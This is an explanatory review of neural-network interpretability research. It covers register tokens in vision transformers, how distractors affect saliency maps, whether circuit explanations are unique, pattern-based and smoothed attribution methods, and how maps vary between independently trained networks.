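In a vision transformer, an extra token called the class token usually summarises the image by gathering information from its patches. An attention map shows how much weight the class token gives to each patch. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues noticed in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that the maps of several modern models had isolated bright spots in plain areas such as sky or walls. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, about 2% of the tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens received high attention, although their patches looked much like the neighbouring ones and added little information.

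To find out what the long vectors contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from a long one. They identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 17.1% of the time from an ordinary token and 79.1% of the time from a long one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network discards the content of redundant patches and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

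A bright spot over the sky in an attention map can therefore correctly show which token the class token gets information from, but mislead readers about which part of the image that information came from, because the token at the sky's position may hold information about the aircraft.

To fix this, they trained models with a few extra blank tokens, called registers, which don't correspond to any part of the image. The bright spots disappeared from the maps. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2, stayed at 84.7% for a classifier trained with labels, and fell from 78.2% to 78.1% for OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. However, the models with registers were trained separately from the originals, so their maps could differ because the networks compute different things.

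Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, avoided this problem by editing trained networks. They traced the long vectors in OpenCLIP to about ten neurons. They could move the bright spots anywhere, even into the shape of a heart, by copying these neurons' highest activation to chosen patches and setting it to zero elsewhere. When they moved the activations to a blank token outside the image, accuracy stayed at 71.3% for the smaller OpenCLIP model and 76.4% for the larger one. Deleting the activations lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 20%. The network therefore depends on the stored information, but hardly on where in the image it is stored. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two trained models, although equal average accuracy does not prove that every prediction stayed the same.

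Later work found that long vectors and bright spots do not always occur together. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original experiments on more models. It confirmed that the two coincide in the largest DINOv2, but in a smaller version it found patches with very high attention and vectors of ordinary length. It also found long vectors in some small models, whereas the 2023 study had linked them mainly to large ones.

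Registers may also leave a deeper problem unsolved. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) scored each patch by the similarity between its final vector and that of the class token. These scores produce a map similar to an attention map, though they are not attention weights. The highest-scoring patch lay inside a box around the labelled object in 68.4% of images for a convolutional ResNet, 42.7% for a vision transformer and 41.5% for a vision transformer with registers.

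They also blanked out patches in the photographs. Removing more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring ones, did not reduce the transformer's accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Removing the lowest-scoring patches caused a sharp drop. The map had therefore ranked the patches in nearly the reverse order of their importance to the network. Shi and colleagues think that information about the object spreads into background tokens during processing, because training rewards the network for labelling the object correctly but not for locating it.

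This result may be compatible with the large loss that Jiang and colleagues caused by deleting the bright spots. They deleted activity inside the network after it had stored information there, while Shi and colleagues blanked out pixels beforehand. If one background patch is missing from the start, the network can presumably store the same information in another.

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026), removing the five most active features from register tokens reduced the similarity between the network's original and altered representations by 48%. Doing the same to the longest background tokens reduced it by only 0.31%. This small drop may not mean that background tokens are unimportant, because the experiment used the small version of DINOv2, in which Darcet and colleagues had found no unusually long vectors. Varma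 and colleagues selected the longest 2.37% of tokens, which may have been ordinary ones. Removing the five least active register features had almost the same effect as removing the five most active, so the 48% drop is not evidence that particular features matter.

### Distracting pictures and irrelevant sentences

The experiments on background patches added no objects to the photographs. In *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced*, Opiełka, Loke and Scholte (2024) pasted a small picture at the edge of each of 1,150 photographs, covering about a tenth of the area. They independently varied whether the small picture blended into the photograph or stood out in colour, brightness and edges, and whether its content was similar to the photograph's or very different.

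Distractor pictures that stood out but had similar content changed the accuracy of four networks by at most 0.5 percentage points. Distractors that blended in but had different content lowered it by 1.5 to 5.7 points. On average, a distractor's content affected accuracy more than its visual prominence did. Yet Opiełka and colleagues report that Grad-CAM maps often highlighted a conspicuous distractor even when the network classified the image correctly.

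The only evidence for that last observation is one illustrated example, with no count of how often it happened. Both the conspicuous and the inconspicuous distractor in the example showed elephants and resembled the main photograph, so a map that marks them as evidence for an elephant is not obviously wrong. The test of correctness was also lenient. It counted the network as correct if any of its five best guesses matched any object labelled in the photograph, so the probabilities could have changed a great deal without affecting the result. A distractor unrelated to the class, like the watermark on the cat and dog photographs, makes a better test.

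The same distinction between a changed answer and a changed explanation applies to irrelevant text. Suppose a classifier with one attention layer gives a film review a score of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 that the review is positive. Someone adds a sentence about the weather, and it receives a quarter of the attention. All the original weights shrink by a quarter, because the weights must still add up to 1. If the vectors of the original words do not change, the new score is three quarters of the old one plus a quarter of whatever score the added sentence would have alone:

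| Score of the added sentence alone | New score of the review | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| −10 | −1 | 0.27 |

The attention weights are equal in all three rows. In the first, the added sentence changed the explanation but not the answer. In the second, it made the model slightly less confident, and in the third it reversed the answer. A reader cannot tell which of these happened from the weight of ¼, but can find out by running the model with and without the sentence. Jain and Wallace made this comparison for single words in their leave-one-out test, and found that the effect of removing a word correlated only weakly with its attention weight.

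If the added sentence reverses the model's answer, a map that highlights it shows a real fault in the model. The map is harder to interpret when the highlighted sentence doesn't change the answer. The method may be wrong, or the model may have reached the same answer in a different way, as the classifier in the earlier film-review experiment did after a few synonyms changed. In a language model, an added sentence can also alter the vectors of all the words after it, so the attention weight on the sentence itself may not show the change.

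Something similar to the bright patches in the sky also occurs in language models. Jiang and colleagues describe earlier findings that these models give excessive attention to a few tokens with very long vectors, called attention sinks. Anyone who treated attention as a measure of importance would overestimate how much those tokens matter.

### Are circuit explanations unique?

Some researchers therefore try to work out the algorithm inside a network instead of relying on heatmaps, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They often search for a circuit, a small set of neurons and connections that can produce a particular behaviour on its own. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations.

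In one example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons had learned the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 valid circuits, meaning ones that still gave the right answer for all the test inputs. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that fitted its activations and those of the neurons feeding it. Each complete set of labels counted as one interpretation, and the circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each.

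Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one is 1, and 1 when both are. It is an OR gate if anything above 0.2 counts as "true", and an AND gate if the threshold is 0.7. When several neurons can each be interpreted in more than one way, the number of combinations can be large, although many are ruled out because the interpretations of later neurons must be consistent with those of earlier ones.

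Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started with possible algorithms and looked for places in the network where each one fitted. To test a fit, they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They ran both searches on networks trained with clean inputs and on networks trained with Gaussian noise added to the inputs:

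| Average per network | Clean training | Noisy training |
|---|---|---|
| Valid circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 |
| Total interpretations | 107,000 | 285,000 |
| Algorithms that fit | 2.70 | 2.56 |
| Places where an algorithm fits | 9.86 | 9.89 |

The first two rows do not multiply to give the third because each is an average over many networks. The changes in the first three rows are statistically significant, but those in the last two are not. Noise therefore led to fewer circuits but more interpretations of them, and had no clear effect on the search that began with algorithms.

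The noise was present during training, so the table compares different networks. It does not show that noise changed the explanation of a fixed network, in the way that perturbing a photograph can change a gradient map. The XOR example is a bigger problem for anyone who expects a single explanation, because its thousands of explanations all describe one network whose weights and predictions stay the same.

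How serious this is depends on what counts as a different explanation. The OR and AND descriptions of the example neuron are based on the same three output values and differ only in the cutoff between true and false. Keeping all three values in the description would remove that ambiguity, but it would not explain why 85 different circuits can each perform the whole task. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people to control it.

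The problem persisted in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

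Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers estimate how much each connection matters and keep the highest-scoring ones. Earlier work found that EAP-IG, a method based on integrated gradients, gives significantly different circuits when the prompts are resampled. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same collection of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found in GPT-2 and Pythia models of different sizes, on tasks including subject-verb agreement. A newer method, CEAP, gave more consistent circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, so at least part of the instability came from the method rather than the model.

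Part of the problem remains even without approximation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), the researchers computed importance scores exactly for the smallest GPT-2 model, and the scores still varied from prompt to prompt. This variation may be genuine, since a model can process two sentences differently. But keeping only connections above a threshold turns small differences in score into different circuits. The study counted all connections equally, so a core set of connections could be stable while the others change.

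*CIRCUS* (2026) looks for such a core by repeating the search under different settings and recording how often each connection appears. It tested models with one to two billion parameters on short factual prompts. A connection that appears under every setting does not depend on one analyst's choice of threshold. Researchers can test separately whether the model's output depends on the connection by disabling it and measuring the change.

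## Can maps be made to ignore noise and distractors?

For the heartbeat input, the gradient map (1, −1) is steady but marks a channel that carries no signal. At the corner of a maximum function, the gradient map is correct for very small changes but flips when the input barely moves. Some methods address the first fault by estimating the distractor from data and leaving it out of the map. Others address the second by smoothing the map or the network, so that nearly identical images get nearly identical maps.

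### Learning a pattern for every neuron

The brain-imaging method uses covariances to recover the signal from a linear model. In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans and colleagues extended it to deep networks by treating each neuron as a small linear model with inputs $x$ and output $y = w^\top x$. An estimator $S(x)$ guesses which part of the input is signal. If the guess is right, the remainder $x - S(x)$ contains only distractor and does not vary with the output:

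$$\mathrm{cov}[x - S(x),\, y] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{cov}[x, y] = \mathrm{cov}[S(x), y]$$

Suppose that the signal always points in the same direction $a$ and grows in proportion to the output, so that $S(x) = a\,y$. The right-hand side is then $a\,\mathrm{var}[y]$, and

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\mathrm{var}[y]}.$$

This is the pattern of Haufe and colleagues, reached by a different route.

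ReLUs complicate matters. A neuron that outputs zero whenever $y$ is negative has to cancel distractors only when $y$ is positive, so the signal may lie in different directions in the two cases. Kindermans and colleagues therefore compute separate patterns for them. The pattern for positive outputs is

$$a_+ = \frac{E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]}{w^\top\left(E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]\right)},$$

where $E_+$ is the average over cases with a positive $y$ and $E$ is the average over all cases.

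For example, suppose a neuron has weights (1, −1) and the heartbeat $d$ averages zero. In half the cases, the signal $s$, a positive number, appears only in the first channel, so the input is $(s + d, d)$ and $y = s$. In the other half, it appears only in the second, so the input is $(d, s + d)$ and $y = -s$. A single pattern fitted to both cases is (½, −½). The two-part version gives $a_+ = (1, 0)$, which is correct whenever the neuron fires.

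PatternNet computes the gradient but replaces the weights at every neuron with $a_+$, which produces a picture of the estimated signal. PatternAttribution uses the weights multiplied by $a_+$, value by value, which produces scores for how much the signal contributed to the output. Learning the patterns for VGG-16 took three to four hours on four graphics processors, while training such a network takes several days. Once the patterns are learned, each map takes a single backward pass.

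### Tests on VGG-16

To measure the quality of an estimator, Kindermans and colleagues subtracted the estimated signal and tried to predict the neuron's output from what was left:

$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v \mathrm{corr}\left(w^\top x,\; v^\top (x - S(x))\right)$$

A perfect estimator leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the output, and it scores 1. In the heartbeat example, an estimator that assumes the signal lies along the weights leaves $\tfrac12 s + d$ in both channels. If the signal $s$ and the heartbeat $d$ have equal variance, this remainder has a correlation of 0.45 with the output, so $\rho$ is 0.55. An estimator that uses the pattern leaves only $d$ in both channels and scores 1.

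The researchers learned the patterns from half of the ImageNet training images, fitted $v$ on the other half, and computed the scores on 50,000 other images. The weights captured some of the signal in the first layer of VGG-16 but did little better than random directions in the higher layers. The learned patterns did much better throughout. The one-part and two-part versions were about equal in all but one of the convolutional layers, but the two-part version was better in the fully connected layers at the end.

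The comparison favours the patterns, because Kindermans and colleagues derived them by optimising this measure. The poor result for the weights is more informative, because DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation implicitly rely on the signal lying along the weights.

The researchers also divided each photograph into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced up to 100 of them with their average colour, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the original class fell fastest, by a large margin, when the two-part pattern set the order. The one-part pattern beat only a random order, although it had done well on individual neurons, so a good estimate at each neuron does not guarantee a good map of the whole network. Maps score better on pixel-removal tests when they mark suppressors, so the two-part version's success is only weak evidence that its maps are free of distractors.

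### Images with a known answer

A better test uses artificial images whose correct pixels are known in advance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* uses the same eight-by-eight layout of signal and distractor as the 2013 brain-imaging simulation. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They scored each map by how often a randomly chosen signal pixel outranked a randomly chosen pixel without signal, so guessing would score 0.5.

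At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfect. PatternNet, PatternAttribution and the linear pattern computed directly from the classifier approached a score of 1. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, with LRP and SHAP in between. LRP and permutation importance rated the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, as more important than the lower left corner, which contained only the signal.

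The two winning neural-network methods had a weakness that did not show in their scores. Their maps for a single image closely matched their average map for the whole dataset and barely reflected the image itself. This does no harm when the signal is always in the same place, but it could in photographs, where an object such as a dog can appear anywhere.

XAI-TRIS, a benchmark from 2024, includes tasks in which a fixed map is not enough. Its images contain T-shaped or L-shaped tetrominoes (figures made of four squares) on a noisy background. In one task the shape stays in place, and in another its position and rotation vary between images. In a third, a version of XOR, both shapes appear in every image, each either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the class depends on whether the two have the same sign. A correct map marks only the pixels of the shapes.

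The background noise is either independent at each pixel or smoothed so that neighbouring pixels are similar. When it is smoothed, the background beside a shape acts as a suppressor, because it reveals the noise on top of the shape and so allows that noise to be subtracted. Independent noise cannot be subtracted this way. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* reports that PatternNet and PatternAttribution had weaknesses on this benchmark, and that simple edge detectors had beaten more advanced methods in tests with suppressors.

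### PatternLocal

The same study proposes PatternLocal (2025), which computes a separate pattern for each image. It has four steps:

1. Simplify the image if necessary, for example by dividing it into superpixels, which are small groups of adjoining pixels.
2. Fit a linear model with weights $w$ to the classifier's behaviour around this image, as LIME does.
3. Apply this linear model to the training images to get an output $\tilde y$ for each, and give more weight to training images that resemble the one being explained.
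4. Compute how each input varies with $\tilde y$ among these weighted images.

With $h(x)$ for the simplified image and $\lambda$ for a constant that steadies the estimate, the scores are

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[h(x), \tilde y]}{\mathrm{var}[\tilde y] + \lambda}.$$

The study illustrates this with two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a distractor $d$ in three channels:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

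The class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The function $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ solves the task because it equals $s_1 s_2$, and its gradient is $(s_2,\, s_1,\, s_1 - s_2)$. If $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, the gradient is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor $x_3$ scores as high as $x_1$.

The local linear model therefore computes $\tilde y = x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$, which equals $s_1 + 2s_2$ because the distractor cancels. The output $\tilde y$ does not covary with $x_3$, and the scores are proportional to (1, 2, 0).

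The exact zero requires a wide neighbourhood. The published derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but giving more weight to similar images changes those covariances. If all three hidden quantities have a variance of 1 and the weighting is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the scores are proportional to about (0.58, 0.92, 0.17). They approach the gradient again as the neighbourhood shrinks. The user therefore has to choose between removing more of the suppressor and relying mainly on images similar to the one being explained.

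On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal did clearly better than the other attribution methods in the XOR task and with moving shapes. But edge detectors matched or beat it when the shapes moved over smoothed noise, because the shapes had sharp outlines. The most direct evidence comes from a variant of the XOR task in which the researchers gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. The other methods got worse as the suppressors became stronger, while PatternLocal hardly changed.

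The results were mixed on the benchmark's brain scans with three to five artificial lesions added. A convolutional network had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. The table gives two scores, and lower is better for both. "Distance" measures how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. "Outside" is the share of importance outside the lesions.

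| Method | Distance, all scores | Outside, all scores | Distance, top scores only | Outside, top scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

When all scores counted, PatternLocal did worse than even the edge detector. When only scores above 0.9 counted, it had the shortest distance, but 83% of its importance lay outside the lesions, compared with an average of 54% for integrated gradients, whose results varied widely (standard deviation 43 percentage points). The researchers suspect that many moderately important superpixels inflated PatternLocal's errors. The scan results support an advantage over LIME, the method PatternLocal corrects, but not a general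 advantage over gradient-based methods.

The researchers also tuned each method's settings on images with known answers. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while gradient maps, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT had none. A doctor looking at a real scan does not have those answers. PatternLocal also needs training images similar to the one being explained, with corresponding parts in roughly the same place. This is realistic for standardised medical scans, but less so for ordinary photographs.

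### Removing correlations before training

A suppressor helps a linear model only because it is correlated with other inputs. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing these correlations beforehand would improve the maps. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes all inputs uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. They tested five whitening or related transformations with 16 attribution methods on small XAI-TRIS images, training new linear models and neural networks on each transformed dataset.

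Three closely related transformations, including one called sphering, worked best. Averaged over all methods and tasks, they raised the scores on smoothed noise almost to the level for independent noise. Cholesky whitening, which handles the pixels one at a time in a fixed order, helped less, as did partial regression, which replaces each pixel with the part of it that cannot be predicted from the other pixels. The gains varied considerably across attribution methods and networks.

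For a model with two inputs, the theoretical ranking is different. Clark and colleagues proved that, of the five transformations, only partial regression completely removes the suppressor's weight in this case. In the heartbeat example, with equal variances, sphering changes the best weights from (1, −1) to about (0.89, −0.45), and partial regression changes them to (1, 0).

But partial regression changes the second input, which was the heartbeat. It subtracts half of the first channel, leaving $(d - s)/2$, which contains some of the signal. Sphering also mixes the two channels. A map of whitened pixels therefore shows the importance of mixtures of pixels, even if each score appears at the position of one original pixel. Clark and colleagues warn that such mixing could make explanations worse when there are more hidden sources than inputs. They conclude that whitening does not fundamentally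 protect against suppressors.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, introduced in 2017, addresses unsteady maps by averaging the maps $h$ of $N$ noisy copies of an image:

$$\bar h(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x - \epsilon_i)$$

Beta-smoothing, which Dombrowski and colleagues proposed in 2019, avoids the repetition. It replaces every ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, but only while computing the map. The original network still makes the predictions. A $\beta$ of about 1 worked well in their experiments.

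A single unit with one input, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, shows why the two methods are related. Its gradient is 1 at $x = 0.1$ and 0 at $x = -0.1$. SmoothGrad averages ones and zeros, so its result is the share of noisy copies that switch the unit on. If the noise follows the bell-shaped distribution

$$p_\beta(\epsilon) = \frac{\beta}{\left(e^{\beta\epsilon/2} + e^{-\beta\epsilon/2}\right)^2},$$

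that share approaches

$$P(\epsilon < x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta x}},$$

which is exactly the gradient of softplus. With $\beta = 1$, both methods give 0.525 at $x = 0.1$ and 0.475 at $x = -0.1$, so the jump from 0 to 1 has become a difference of 0.05. SmoothGrad needs infinitely many copies to match this exactly. With 10 copies, its result typically misses by about 0.16, and with 50 copies by about 0.07.

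Dombrowski and colleagues proved the link only for networks with one layer, but they observed that the two methods produce similar-looking maps for deeper networks. When they applied beta-smoothing to their manipulated photographs, the original maps reappeared for all six attribution methods. They also tried to manipulate the smoothed maps directly, but this worked much less well than it did on unsmoothed maps. SmoothGrad protected the maps about equally well but typically needed 10 to 50 passes through the network, while beta-smoothing needed one. The measurements by Nishankar and colleagues on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B showed that SmoothGrad also helps on newer networks.

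Too much smoothing removes the information along with the noise. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the gradient of the single unit approaches ½ for every input, so the map becomes perfectly steady but no longer depends on the image. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that gradient maps with a small $\beta$ resembled maps from Guided Backpropagation, PatternAttribution and a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues later showed that these methods largely ignore the network's later layers, so the maps may be steadier partly because they are less faithful to the network.

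### Training steadier networks

It is also possible to reduce the curvature of the network itself. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, measured curvature as the size of the second derivatives relative to the gradient:

$$C(x) = \frac{\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\| + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Adding noise of length $r$ to the image changes the gradient by a fraction of at most about $r \times C(x)$. The low-curvature networks use a shifted softplus function with an adjustable $\beta$, and training penalises large values of $\beta$. They also limit how much each layer can amplify its input.

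They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 in several ways. The alternatives included a penalty on large gradients and adversarial training. The attacks in the table changed each test image by a total length of 0.2:

| Training | Average curvature | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Seconds per training pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 271 | 77.4 | 16.1 | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 70 | 77.4 | 16.2 | 100 |
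| Low-curvature | 70 | 77.3 | 17.7 | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 89 | 77.2 | 38.1 | 270 |
| Low-curvature with gradient penalty | 25 | 77.3 | 42.7 | 350 |
| Adversarial training | 64 | 77.0 | 45.0 | 500 |

The alternative that needed the least computation, softplus with a penalty on large weights, reduced the curvature as much as the more elaborate low-curvature design. Combining low curvature with a gradient penalty reduced the curvature to less than a tenth of the standard network's, with almost no loss of accuracy. For noise of length 0.001, the average curvatures suggest that the gradient can change by at most about 27% in the standard network and 2.5% in the combined one. In tests with random noise, the measured improvement was also about tenfold.

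This is good evidence for the geometric explanation of unstable maps, because the networks had similar accuracy and the researchers used the same gradient method on all of them. They did not test whether the steadier gradients marked the right pixels or cover the self-attention layers of transformers.

Resistance to attacks also tends to make maps easier to read, and Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer an explanation. For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, the shortest change that reverses the decision has length

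$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient map. For images of equal length, a classifier that is harder to fool must have a map that looks more like the image. Etmann and colleagues checked this on MNIST and ImageNet by training networks with gradient penalties of different strengths. The median similarity between map and image rose with the median robustness, although it levelled off on MNIST.

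A map can look like the image and still be wrong. For the heartbeat input (4, 3), the weights (1, −1) put the input only 0.71 from the decision boundary. The weights (4, 3) would put it at a distance of 5, the largest possible, and the map would match the input perfectly, but the classifier would add the heartbeat instead of cancelling it. Etmann and colleagues also note that their similarity measure depends on how the images are encoded. BlockMNIST provides stronger evidence for adversarial training, because the uninformative block stayed dark in the gradient maps of the adversarially trained networks.

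Anyone who hasn't yet trained a network can train it in a way that gives steadier gradients. But if a hospital already uses a classifier, retraining it produces a different network, whose map may not explain the original's decisions. Whitening has the same problem because it also requires new training. Beta-smoothing keeps the trained weights, but its map comes from a smoothed version of the network.

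### Recoded inputs and repeated training

Averaging over noisy copies does not protect a map against recoding. Suppose that someone adds a constant $m$ to every image and compensates in the first layer. Each noisy copy then contains the same shift, so averaged gradient times input becomes

$$E\left[(x + m - \epsilon) \odot \nabla f(x - \epsilon)\right] = E\left[(x - \epsilon) \odot \nabla f(x - \epsilon)\right] + m \odot E\left[\nabla f(x - \epsilon)\right],$$

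where $\odot$ means multiplication value by value. In the heartbeat example, a shift of (−4, 0) still changes the scores from (4, −3) to (0, −3), however many copies go into the average. An averaged gradient map is not affected by the shift, but it still depends on the units of each input, just as the ordinary gradient map does.

Maps also vary from one trained network to the next. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), trained 30 networks of the same design from different random starting weights. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the 18-layer networks reached accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, the researchers divided the length of the average map by the total standard deviation across the networks. A ratio below 1 means that the differences between networks are larger than what their maps have in common.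 These are the results for the 18-layer networks:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 1.59 | 2.36 |

SmoothGrad made almost no difference here, because it averages over changes to the image while the network stays the same. Only Grad-CAM had a ratio clearly above 1, but its maps are coarse, and some still differed enough to suggest different interpretations. Random choices in training other than the starting weights also made the maps differ. When all the networks started from the same weights and only these other choices varied, the ratio for gradient maps rose from 0.69 to just 0.83.

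Individual maps may be correct even when the ratio is low, since two networks may have learned to rely on different parts of the image. But for someone using a network to study a disease, these differences are noise. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of many independently trained networks. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks raise it about 5.5-fold and 50 networks about 7-fold, but training them takes 30 or 50 times as much computation.

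The averaged map shows what the networks have in common, which may differ from what the one network in use relies on. It also keeps any error they share. Every well-trained linear model of the heartbeat data subtracts the second channel, so an average of their maps still marks that channel, however many models are included.
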